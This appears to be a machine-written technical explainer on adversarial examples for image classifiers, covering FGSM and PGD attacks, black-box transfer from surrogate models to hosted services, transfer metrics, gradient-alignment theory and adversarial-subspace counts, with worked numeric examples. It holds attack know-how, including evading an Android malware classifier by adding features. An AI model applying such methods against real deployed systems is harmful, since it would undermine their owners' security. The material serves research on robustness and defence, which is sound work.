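# Transfer of FGSM and PGD adversarial examples between neural networks: model size and feature-space dimension

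## Adversarial examples, the two attacks and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer, while a person would still give the right one. In image recognition, where most of the research has been done, the alteration is often too faint to see. An example built against one neural network often works against another, even one whose internals the attacker has never seen. This is called transfer, or transferability. Its frequency varies greatly with the method of attack, the size and training of both networks, and perhaps the number of independent directions in which a small change makes them give wrong answers.

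### Classifiers, gradients and small perturbations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes a probability for each class. It does this in a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set, and the last layer outputs the probabilities. A classifier of handwritten digits outputs ten probabilities, and the largest one decides the label. The loss, L(x, y), measures how badly the output for an image x fits its correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y. A classifier that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

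An attack changes the image to raise the loss while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. The attacker needs the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. A positive entry means that brightening that pixel slightly raises the loss, and the size of the entry gives the rate. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes all the entries in one backward pass.

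*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition, in which x′ is an adversarial version of x if the distance between them is below a small bound ε and the classifier labels them differently. Most transfer studies measure distance as the largest change to any single pixel value, with ε as the perturbation budget. Some papers state ε on a scale of 0 to 255 and others on a scale of 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 in one paper is 8/255, or about 0.03, in another. The stock example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed a well-known image network's answer by altering a panda photograph with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also illustrates the definition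 with a panda.

Adversarial changes cause errors because of their direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

### The first reports of transfer, and why they worried people

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported both adversarial examples and their transfer between networks. They used a numerical optimizer to search for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's label, which worked reliably but slowly. Networks with other architectures, or trained on other subsets of the data, often misclassified the resulting images too.

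Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single gradient step. They argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation that works against one is likely to work against another. To test this, they generated adversarial digits using a deep network and tested them on two shallow models, one linear (softmax regression) and one whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point (a radial basis function, or RBF, network). When both the deep network and the shallow model made a mistake, the linear model chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, and they acknowledge that linearity does not account for every shared mistake.

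In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Transfer is a security problem because it lets a black-box attacker work without the model's gradients, by training another model, generating adversarial images against it, and sending those images to the real system. The attacker's own model is called the surrogate (many papers write "source model" or "substitute"), and the model under attack is called the target.

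In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a surrogate network to attack a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained networks automatically and kept their internals hidden. They sent the classifier 150 digits to label, trained the surrogate on the answers, used the surrogate's gradients to make more images in directions where its output was changing, and had those labelled too. After six rounds, the surrogate classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, but adversarial digits built on it fooled the hosted classifier 84.24% of the time. Another surrogate, which started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67.00% accuracy, but its adversarial digits still fooled the classifier 78.72% of the time, so evidently a surrogate does not have to be an accurate copy.

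The surrogate does not have to be the same kind of model as the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google using a logistic regression surrogate and 800 queries, and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% respectively. In their laboratory comparison, adversarial examples transferred between digit classifiers of the same type, trained on separate sets of 10,000 images, at rates above 94% for logistic regression and at least 49% for deep networks. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, made adversarial images on a deep network and tested them on classifiers whose only input is hand-designed summaries of edge directions. Those classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy. Keeping a model's weights secret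 is therefore a weak defence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the transferability of attacks its own heading in its taxonomy.

### FGSM and PGD

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel by the full perturbation budget, up where the gradient of the loss is positive and down where it is negative, regardless of the gradient's size. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the budget could raise it more. The method is exact in this sense for logistic regression and approximate for deep networks.

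Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for a per-pixel budget clips any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is equivalent to descent on the negative loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard strong attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They start it from a random point inside the budget instead of from the clean image.

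An invented two-pixel image, with values 120 and 60 and a budget of 8, shows the difference between the two attacks. The first pixel may range from 112 to 128 and the second from 52 to 68, so the permitted images form a square. In this example, the surrogate's loss rises above its clean value by (10u + 3v − uv)/100, where u and v are the changes to the first and second pixels. Both entries of the gradient are positive at the clean image, so FGSM adds 8 to each pixel, which produces (128, 68) and raises the loss by 0.40.

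PGD with a step size of 4, started for the moment from the clean image, goes another way.

| Step | Signs of the gradient | Pixels before clipping | Pixels after clipping | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, + | (124, 64) | (124, 64) | 0.36 |
| 2 | +, − | (128, 60) | (128, 60) | 0.80 |
| 3 | +, − | (132, 56) | (128, 56) | 1.00 |
| 4 | +, − | (132, 52) | (128, 52) | 1.20 |

Once the first pixel has increased by more than 3, brightening the second pixel lowers the loss. PGD recomputes the gradient at its second step and starts darkening the second pixel, whereas FGSM takes its only step using the initial gradient. The term uv causes this reversal. Without it, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and both attacks would end at (128, 68).

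A random start changes the path the attack takes. From (114, 65), another point in the square, the same attack needs seven steps to reach (128, 52). After four steps it has only reached (128, 64), with a rise of 0.60, so the result depends on the number of steps as well as their size. A second clipping keeps pixel values within the valid range. If the second pixel had started at 250, FGSM would have raised it to 258 and then clipped it to 255.

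Published settings are of the same order. Mądry and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Hsain and colleagues use 10 steps of 2/255 with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. "PGD" therefore refers to a family of attacks, and two results can differ just because the number or size of the steps differs.

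BIM (the basic iterative method), I-FGSM and IGSM are all common names for the iterative sign attack without the random start, the version in the table above. Kurakin and colleagues use BIM with steps of one pixel value, and their rule gives 20 steps at a budget of 16. These attacks are closely related to PGD, and for most questions about transfer the random start matters less than the choice between one step and many.

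If networks were linear, a one-step attack would be enough. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that in piecewise-linear networks, a clean image and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more region boundaries than a random one. This contradicts the strict form of the linear explanation. The linear approximation can still be useful, since Mądry and colleagues observe that at small perturbation budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to produce examples close to those from PGD.

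They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images. The final losses were nearly the same from run to run, although the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. Two runs can therefore be equally strong against the surrogate but produce quite different images, which may not transfer equally well to a target.

### Two ways to count a transfer

There are two natural ways to score a batch of adversarial images. The prefiltered transfer rate is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. The unfiltered target error is the target's error rate on all the images, whether or not they fool the surrogate. The two measures can rank a pair of attacks in opposite order.

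Take an invented case of 1,000 images, with the simplification that an image which fails to fool the surrogate never fools the target.

| Attack | Fool the surrogate | Also fool the target | Prefiltered transfer rate | Unfiltered target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 600 | 330 | 55% | 33% |
| PGD | 950 | 430 | 45% | 43% |

FGSM has the higher prefiltered transfer rate, but PGD causes the higher unfiltered error. Under the simplification, the unfiltered error is the prefiltered rate multiplied by the attack's success rate on the surrogate, and PGD's greater success there more than makes up for its lower prefiltered rate. Kurakin and colleagues describe the prefiltered rate as the error facing a target when the attacker first checks each image on the surrogate and discards the failures. That rate is relevant to an attacker with many images to choose from, while the unfiltered error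 is a better guide for one who needs a particular photograph to fool the target.

The prefiltered rate has a subtler weakness, which is that each attack is scored only on the images where it fools the surrogate, so the two attacks are scored on different sets. FGSM's 600 images are probably the easier ones. Suppose that PGD fools the surrogate on all 600 and on 350 harder images, and that 350 of its 430 transfers are among the easier 600. Its transfer rate is then 58% on those 600, compared with 55% for FGSM, and 23% on the harder 350, where FGSM has no successes. PGD would be the better attack on both groups but still have the lower prefiltered rate overall.

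The unfiltered error is also flawed, because it includes mistakes that the target makes without any attack. Kurakin and colleagues' standard ImageNet network labels 78.4% of clean photographs correctly, so an attack that changed nothing would still produce an error of about 22%. Some papers deal with this by reporting the fall in accuracy. Mądry and colleagues report the accuracy that remains. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on adversarial examples to resist them, keeps 64.2% accuracy against PGD images from an independently trained copy. Its unfiltered error is therefore 35.8%, compared with 12.7% on clean images.

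"Transferability" can refer to either measure. Papernot and colleagues use it for the unfiltered error in the MetaMind study. In the comparison of model types, they tuned their attacks until the surrogate misclassified nearly every image, which makes the two measures almost equal. Kurakin's team reported both measures, and FGSM's lead over BIM was smaller without filtering. Comparisons also need to use the same budget, ε, because a larger ε increased transfer for every attack Kurakin's team tried.

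### Three meanings of dimension, and several of capacity

The first quantity that papers call dimension is the number of input coordinates. A 28 by 28 greyscale digit has 784, and a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model whose n weights have average magnitude m, an FGSM perturbation shifts the output by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of coordinates. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the shift is 0.78 for the digit and 3.07 for the colour image, although no pixel value changes by more than 0.1 in either.

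The dimension of the adversarial subspace is the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fool a model on a given image. It depends on the model, the image and the perturbation budget. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found about 44 such perturbations on average for one digit-classification network, out of a possible 784.

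Representation width, finally, is the number of units in a hidden layer. It can exceed the number of inputs. One of Mądry's digit networks, for example, has a layer of 1,024 units. A layer may also store more features than it has units, so the directions representing those features must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. A claim that transfer depends on "dimension" could refer to any of these, and evidence about input size does not show how width affects transfer.

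Capacity is a model's ability to fit its training data. Papers measure it by depth (the number of layers), width, the number of parameters, or how weakly training restrains the weights. These measures do not always change together. Doubling the filters in every layer of a convolutional network roughly quadruples its weights without changing its depth. Adding layers increases depth and parameters but need not change the width. Loosening the penalty on large weights lets a network fit its data more closely without changing its depth, width or number of parameters. Partly for this reason, Kurakin and colleagues varied the filter count from half to twice the normal number, after an earlier test with a deeper network had changed many aspects of the architecture at once.

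Low-capacity models can differ widely in how they respond to FGSM. On digits perturbed with FGSM at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues' shallow softmax classifier was wrong 99.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 79.3%. Their shallow RBF network was wrong 55.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes.

### "From large to small"

Adversarial examples are often said to transfer better from large models to small ones than the other way round. Comparing the two directions swaps both the surrogate and the target, so a difference in error could come from either. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between two networks that differed in training. Examples built on an ordinary network produced an error of 19.6% on an adversarially trained one, while examples built on the adversarially trained network produced an error of 40.9% on the ordinary one.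 This does not show that the adversarially trained network is the better surrogate, because it was also a harder target, with an error of only 17.9% on examples built against itself.

Comparing models of different sizes raises the same difficulty. Suppose that 60% of examples transfer from a large model to a small one and 40% from the small to the large. If 60% also transfer between two separately trained small models, and 40% between two large ones, the target alone explains the gap. If instead 40% transfer between the small models and 60% between the large ones, the surrogate alone explains it. The first two figures are not enough to distinguish these cases. Testing whether the large model is a good surrogate requires a fixed target and a range of surrogates, while testing whether the small model is an easy target requires a fixed surrogate and a range of targets.

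## Gradient theory: target sensitivity, gradient alignment and loss variance

The surrogate's gradient determines the direction in which an attacker moves an image, and the target's gradient determines how much that move raises the target's loss. The two models' effects can therefore be separated mathematically. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived measures of each effect and tested them on small classifiers. They concluded that attacks transfer better from simpler surrogates, whose losses change little when the model is retrained. They compared this to averaging gradients over several models, which earlier studies had found to improve transfer.

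### From the surrogate's gradient to the target's loss

Let g be the target's input gradient at the clean image x, and ĝ the surrogate's. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. If the change is small, the target's loss is roughly linear in it:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g

The product δ·g is the sum, over all pixels, of the change in each pixel times the matching entry of the target's gradient. An attacker who could see g would choose δ to maximize this product. Without access to g, the attacker maximizes δ·ĝ instead.

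The best δ depends on how the budget limits it. Suppose that the budget is Euclidean, meaning that the length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) may not exceed ε. The attacker then does best to move straight along the surrogate's gradient, with δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Putting this δ into the linear approximation gives the rise in the target's loss:

ΔL ≈ ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε‖g‖

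The right-hand side is the rise that a white-box attack on the target would achieve. A transferred attack reaches it only if the two gradients point the same way. Multiplying and dividing the middle expression by ‖g‖ splits it into two factors:

ΔL ≈ ε × S × R, where S = ‖g‖ and R = (ĝ·g)/(‖ĝ‖‖g‖)

S is the size of the target's input gradient, and it sets the maximum increase in the target's loss for a given perturbation size. R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's input gradients, and it gives the fraction of that maximum that the transferred attack reaches. R is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A negative value means that the attack lowers the target's loss. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a steeper surrogate loss does not by itself make the transferred attack stronger.

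The third measure, loss variance or V, is a property of the surrogate alone. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given image when the attacker retrains it on fresh samples of data:

V = E[L̂²] − (E[L̂])²

L̂ is the surrogate's loss and E is the average over training samples. If three retrained copies have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the same image, V is 0.06. If the losses are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, V is about 0.007. V does not appear in the formula for ΔL, so the case for it rests on experiments and a separate argument about how iterative attacks go wrong.

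### Three budgets, one pair of gradients

In a two-pixel example, the surrogate gradient is (3, 4), the target gradient is (4, −1) and ε = 0.1. The gradients have lengths 5 and 4.123. The Euclidean attack changes the pixels by (0.06, 0.08), which raises the target's loss by 0.06 × 4 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.16. An attacker who knew the target's gradient could have raised it by 0.412. The ratio of the two increases is 0.388, which matches the formula R = 8/(5 × 4.123).

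The same two gradients give quite different results under other limits on the perturbation. Limiting the largest change to any pixel leads to the sign attack, FGSM. If the limit is on the sum of the changes, the attacker changes only the pixel where the surrogate's gradient is largest.

| What the budget limits | Perturbation | Rise in target's loss | Best possible rise | Fraction reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
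| Euclidean length | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.16 | 0.412 | 0.39 |
| Largest change | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sum of changes | (0, 0.1) | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.25 |

The rises in different rows cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the attacks' budgets permit different amounts of change. For example, the sign attack's perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.141. The fractions are more useful for comparing the attacks.

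Since FGSM uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, each pixel where the two models' gradient signs agree adds ε times the absolute value of the target's gradient entry to the target's loss, and each pixel where they disagree subtracts it. In the example, the first pixel adds 0.4 and the second subtracts 0.1. If A is the share of the target's summed absolute gradient that lies in pixels with matching signs, FGSM achieves a fraction 2A − 1 of the largest possible rise in loss. In the example, A is 4/5, so the fraction is 0.6. To first order, FGSM therefore raises the target's loss whenever A is greater than 1/2.

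Counting matching signs can be misleading, since only one of the two pixels matches here and yet the attack works rather well. The cosine can be misleading too. If the surrogate's gradient were (1, 4), it would be perpendicular to the target's, so R would be 0 and the Euclidean attack would gain nothing, but FGSM would still produce (0.1, 0.1) and gain 0.3. R is exactly the right measure for a single Euclidean step but only a rough guide for a sign attack. For PGD, the calculation at the clean image covers only the first step.

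### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the three measures on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a separate 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test images. The surrogates learned from the true labels, so the attacker never had to query the target.

They trained two versions of each learner, with similar accuracy but different complexity, by weakening or strengthening the regularization (the penalty that keeps a model's weights small). The learners were logistic regression, ridge classification, a linear support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that seeks the boundary with the widest margin), an SVM with an RBF kernel (which allows a curved boundary), and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Random forests, which are collections of decision trees, served only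 as targets because they have no gradient. The attack took many gradient steps within a limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation, so it resembled PGD more than FGSM, but it did not use the signs of the gradient.

The table shows results at ε = 1, which would be a change of about 0.036 per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels. The transferred errors are unfiltered and averaged over all twelve targets.

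| Learner | Error caused by complex surrogate | Error caused by simple surrogate | White-box error of complex model | White-box error of simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 12% | 23% | 96% | 19% |
| RBF SVM | 19% | 22% | 17% | 10% |
| Logistic regression | 14% | 18% | 89% | 60% |
| Ridge | 12% | 16% | 100% | 83% |
| Neural network | 19% | 21% | 31% | 21% |

In every row, the simple version is the better surrogate and is harder to fool. The surrogates differ more at ε = 2 than at ε = 5, where almost every attack works and the two networks differ by one point. At ε = 2, the linear SVM's figures are 22% for the complex version and 69% for the simple one, and the neural network's are 56% and 66%. The linear SVM's gap is large partly because its regularization setting differed by a factor of 10,000 between versions, compared with a factor of 10 for logistic regression.

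The neural networks allow the comparison that a claim about transfer "from large to small" needs. These are the errors at ε = 2:

| Surrogate | Complex network as target | Simple network as target |
|---|---|---|
| Complex network | 60% | 46% |
| Simple network | 67% | 58% |

The simple surrogate is more effective against both targets, and the complex target is easier to fool with either surrogate, so attacks from simple to complex are the most successful and attacks from complex to simple the least. This is the opposite of the usual claim that attacks transfer better from large models to small ones, at least when "large" means weakly regularized.

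A binomial test on the ten repetitions gave p-values below 0.01 for all five learners at ε = 1, for both surrogates and targets. A two-sided test can reach that level only if all ten repetitions agree, so the direction of the effect is very consistent on this dataset, even where its size is modest.

Gradient alignment, R, predicted transfer well. Across the 100 pairings of ten surrogates with ten differentiable targets, R correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of transferred error to white-box error at ε = 1, and at 0.99 with the similarity between the perturbations built on the surrogate and on the target at ε = 5. Both p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰, although the 100 pairings come from only ten types of model and so are not fully independent.

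The simple linear SVM shows why an attacker needs to consider S as well as R. As a surrogate, it had an alignment of 0.88 with a simple linear SVM trained on other data and only 0.32 with a complex one. Yet at ε = 1 its attacks caused an error of 14% on the simple target and 28% on the complex one. These errors were 0.74 and 0.29 of the targets' white-box errors, not far from the two values of R. The complex target still had the higher transferred error because it was more sensitive, which made its white-box error much higher. In a 2019 conference talk, Demontis and colleagues gave an example of how regularization changes S, in which the average gradient size was 0.16 for the complex RBF SVM and 0.08 for the simple one.

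They repeated the experiment on DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is a list of features, such as permissions, that are either present or absent. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none, so that the malware kept working. Simple surrogates again transferred better on average. With 30 added features, the linear SVM's figures were 43% for the complex version and 62% for the simple one. The neural network's were closer, at 58% for the complex version and 62% for the simple one, and the two versions were tied with 5 or 10 added features. R still correlated with the error ratio, but less strongly (0.69).

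### Why a simpler surrogate might transfer better

Demontis and colleagues propose that local optima explain why adversarial examples transfer better from simple surrogates. Plotted against one feature, a complex surrogate's loss can be pictured as a line with many narrow peaks. An iterative attack climbs the nearest peak and stops there. Retraining the same model on another sample from the same source moves the peaks, so the adversarial example may end up in a dip. A simple surrogate's loss has one broad hill that hardly moves, so an example near its top remains effective on other models, including complex ones.

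Nearby peaks would also explain their observation that a smaller change is enough to fool a complex model. One digit needed a perturbation of 0.45 to fool the complex linear SVM and 1.7 to fool the simple one. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate would therefore produce a smaller perturbation on the complex model. To avoid this, they made each attack maximize the surrogate's confidence in the wrong answer within the full budget.

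Local optima cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear SVM showed the largest gap and its loss has no local optima. The attack maximized the classifier's score with its sign set against the correct class, and for a linear model that loss is linear in the input. Unstable gradient directions explain this case better. The gradients of two complex linear SVMs trained on separate samples of digits had an alignment of 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two simple ones. For neural networks, the alignment was 0.65 for complex models and 0.80 for simple ones.

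Simple geometry connects this instability to transfer. Suppose each retrained surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part that all models share and a random part perpendicular to it. If the two parts are equally long, the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared direction. If the random part is three times as long, the cosine falls to 0.32. Stronger regularization shrinks the random part, and averaging over several models or smoothing a noisy gradient might do the same.

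V measures this instability only indirectly, because it is the variance of the loss and a transferred attack depends on gradients. If retraining added a different constant to the loss each time, V would rise even though every gradient, and so every attack, stayed the same. A low V is also helpful only among models that have learned the task, since a model so heavily regularized that it produces the same output for every image would have almost no loss variance but would be useless as a surrogate.

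With a fifth of the surrogate data (1,180 images), the error caused by the simple network's adversarial examples at ε = 2 fell only from 66% to 58%, and the error caused by the complex linear SVM's examples rose from 22% to 41%. The variance account would predict a fall for the SVM, because a smaller sample should make a model less stable. The error probably rose because an SVM's weight penalty counts for more when there are fewer examples to fit, which makes the model simpler in effect.

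### How far the result extends

The experiments varied complexity mainly through regularization. The two networks trained on digits had identical layers and about 42,000 weights each, and differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The results therefore don't show the effect of depth or width, and the networks were tiny by current standards.

S and V can also be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the easiest to fool, because different models' losses are on different scales. R can be compared across algorithms because a cosine does not depend on scale. Simple surrogates were not always better, even within the same study. In poisoning attacks, where the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the test image, the best surrogates were generally those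 whose regularization matched the target's.

The linear approximation also limits the theory. A deep network's loss is curved, and the effect of curvature grows with the square of the perturbation size, so gradient alignment at the clean image is a poor guide to the effect of a large step. For the Euclidean attack above, the linear term predicts that the target's loss rises by 0.16 at ε = 0.1. If the loss has a second derivative of −10 along the attack's direction, the curvature term is half the second derivative times ε², or −0.05, and the true rise is 0.11. At ε = 0.4 the linear term predicts a rise of 0.64, but the curvature term is −0.80, so the attack lowers the target's loss by 0.16.

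### Tests on larger networks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, applied the theory to deep networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. They trained surrogates by many methods and used PGD to attack several other architectures. Instead of V, they measured smoothness, meaning low curvature of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image. They argue that a smoother loss has fewer and wider peaks near the image, so smoothness is roughly the opposite of complexity in the earlier study.

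Gradient alignment and smoothness both predicted the success rate, with correlations across targets and budgets of 0.59 to 0.92 for alignment and 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness. On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more as the budget grew. With a ResNet-50 as the target, its correlation with success rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while alignment's fell from 0.91 to 0.76. A growing curvature term would produce this pattern. The trend was weaker on ImageNette.

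Gradient alignment between deep networks can be low even when attacks transfer well. An ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16 had an average gradient cosine of 0.141 on CIFAR-10, yet PGD examples built on the ResNet fooled the VGG 71.4% of the time at a budget of 8/255. To first order, a Euclidean step with that alignment would produce 14% of the white-box rise in loss. That can be enough if the white-box rise is many times what a wrong answer requires.

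*FlyHack* (2026) reports an even lower alignment in small networks. Convolutional networks of the same size had a mean gradient cosine of −0.08, but half of the attacks transferred between them at a fixed budget. Models based on the wiring of a fly's visual system had a cosine of 0.14 and a transfer rate of 0.61. When each attack's budget was scaled to the surrogate's sensitivity, the order reversed, with rates of 0.29 for the convolutional networks and 0.15 for the fly models. The convolutional averages may be unreliable because they come from only two networks of each size. Still, the reversal illustrates that R predicts a fraction of the possible rise in loss, not a success rate.

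Correlations also don't show whether gradient alignment causes transfer or just accompanies it. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) addressed this by adding a training penalty that pushed the gradients of two models apart. The penalty could produce models for which an example that fooled one did not fool the other. This supports a causal role for alignment, though such training may also change the models in other ways. General similarity scores for pairs of networks seem less informative. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared these scores with attack success and found no attack for which the two were consistently correlated across all models.

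Choosing the smoothest surrogate works less well on deep networks than choosing an aligned one. Zhang and colleagues compared a direct penalty on input gradients with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. The penalty produced smoother models, which were the better surrogates in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on ImageNette but the worse ones in 11 of 12 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that smoothness alone does not determine which surrogate is better, since training methods also change alignment.

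In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) report a similar reversal among ResNet-50 surrogates trained on ImageNet. Attacks from an ordinary surrogate succeeded 41.2% of the time against Swin-B, an image transformer. Adversarial training, which makes a model's loss smoother, raised this to 88.4% with a budget of 0.5/255 but only to 44.4% with a budget of 8/255. In a larger sample, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to white-box attack and found that attacks from more robust surrogates did not transfer better.

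Jiang and Chen also tested whether alignment at the clean image can explain the outcome of a ten-step attack. They ran attacks with and without randomly resizing the image at each step, and recorded how resizing changed the agreement between the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients. The change at the clean image did not predict which images would switch between success and failure in any of eight surrogate–target pairs, but the change averaged over the attack's path did in all eight, with a median correlation of 0.22. A measure based on the target's margin (the gap between its score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class), summed along the path, had a correlation of 0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation between images.

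## Measuring how many adversarial directions two models share

Gradient alignment compares two models using one direction from each, but small changes in many directions can fool a network. Tramèr and colleagues counted these directions and found that, on average, about 25 of those that fooled one digit classifier also fooled another. They argued that models with more vulnerable directions are more likely to share some, which would help explain why transfer is common. The count depends heavily on the perturbation budget and on the image's distance from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. Two models can also each have many vulnerable directions without adversarial examples transferring between them.

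### Input dimension and restricted attacks

The number of input coordinates, n, limits how many perpendicular directions can exist and also affects how strongly a model responds to a perturbation. FGSM's effect on a linear model grows in proportion to n, because the attack matches each coordinate's change to the sign of its weight, so all the contributions add up. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would grow only with √n. For the 784-pixel digit in the earlier example, the shift would be about 0.03 instead of 0.78. More coordinates therefore widen the gap between adversarial and random changes, provided that the weights don't shrink. If doubling the number of pixels halves every weight, the adversarial shift stays the same.

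In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let PGD change only a random subset of the coordinates, drawn anew for each image. They ran 16 steps of the attack on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 coordinates. The attack's success dropped sharply only when the subset contained less than about 10% of the coordinates.

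When the attacker could change only k of the n coordinates, success under a per-pixel budget ε depended almost entirely on ε × k/n, so an attacker limited to a quarter of the coordinates needed four times the budget. Under a Euclidean budget, success depended on ε × √(k/n), so the same attacker needed only twice the budget. Both rules follow from a linear model. A random quarter of the coordinates holds on average a quarter of the sum of absolute weights, which determines the effect of a sign attack. It also holds about a quarter of the sum of squared weights, and so about half of the weight vector's length, which determines the effect of a Euclidean attack.

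These were white-box attacks, so they show how dimension affects a model's vulnerability, not how it affects transfer. In the linear approximation, a random restriction weakens transferred and white-box attacks by about the same factor. A transferred attack should therefore achieve about the same fraction of the white-box rise in loss as it would without the restriction.

### Counting perpendicular directions

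Tramèr and colleagues' most successful method, the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace, starts from the linear approximation. Let g be the model's input gradient at an image, d the number of input coordinates, and γ the rise in loss needed for a wrong answer. The method looks for the largest set of perturbations r₁, …, rₖ that are perpendicular to one another, have a Euclidean length of at most ε, and each satisfy rᵢ·g ≥ γ. The size of that set is

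k = min(⌊(ε‖g‖/γ)²⌋, d)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

To see why there can't be more, let α = γ/(ε‖g‖). This is the smallest cosine that a perturbation of length ε can have with the gradient and still raise the loss by γ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Each of the k squared cosines must be at least α², so kα² ≤ 1 and k ≤ 1/α².

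An attacker can reach this limit using the edges of a cube. The diagonal of a k-dimensional cube makes the same angle with all k edges that meet at its corner, and the cosine of that angle is 1/√k. If the attacker rotates the cube until its diagonal points along the gradient g, these edges give k perpendicular directions whose cosine with g is 1/√k, which is at least α whenever k ≤ 1/α².

| Budget ε | Gradient norm ‖g‖ | Required rise γ | Number of directions |
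|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 44 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 177 |

In the first row, each of the 44 directions lies about 81° from the gradient and achieves 15% of the best possible rise, which is 10. That is just enough, because the required rise is 1.5.

The original paper has two slips here. It gives α as ε‖g‖/γ, the reciprocal of the correct value. That would make α 6.67 in the first row, but the lemma requires α to lie between 0 and 1. The paper also describes the number of directions as proportional to γ and inversely proportional to ε, but the number falls with the square of γ and rises with the square of ε. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) give the correct formula in *D4*.

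For a linear model, γ/‖g‖ is the distance D from the image to the decision boundary, so the count is (ε/D)², rounded down and capped at d. The count therefore depends on the model only through D. Doubling the budget ε quadruples the "dimension" of the adversarial subspace without any change in the model. A network with a higher count than another may simply be easier to fool.

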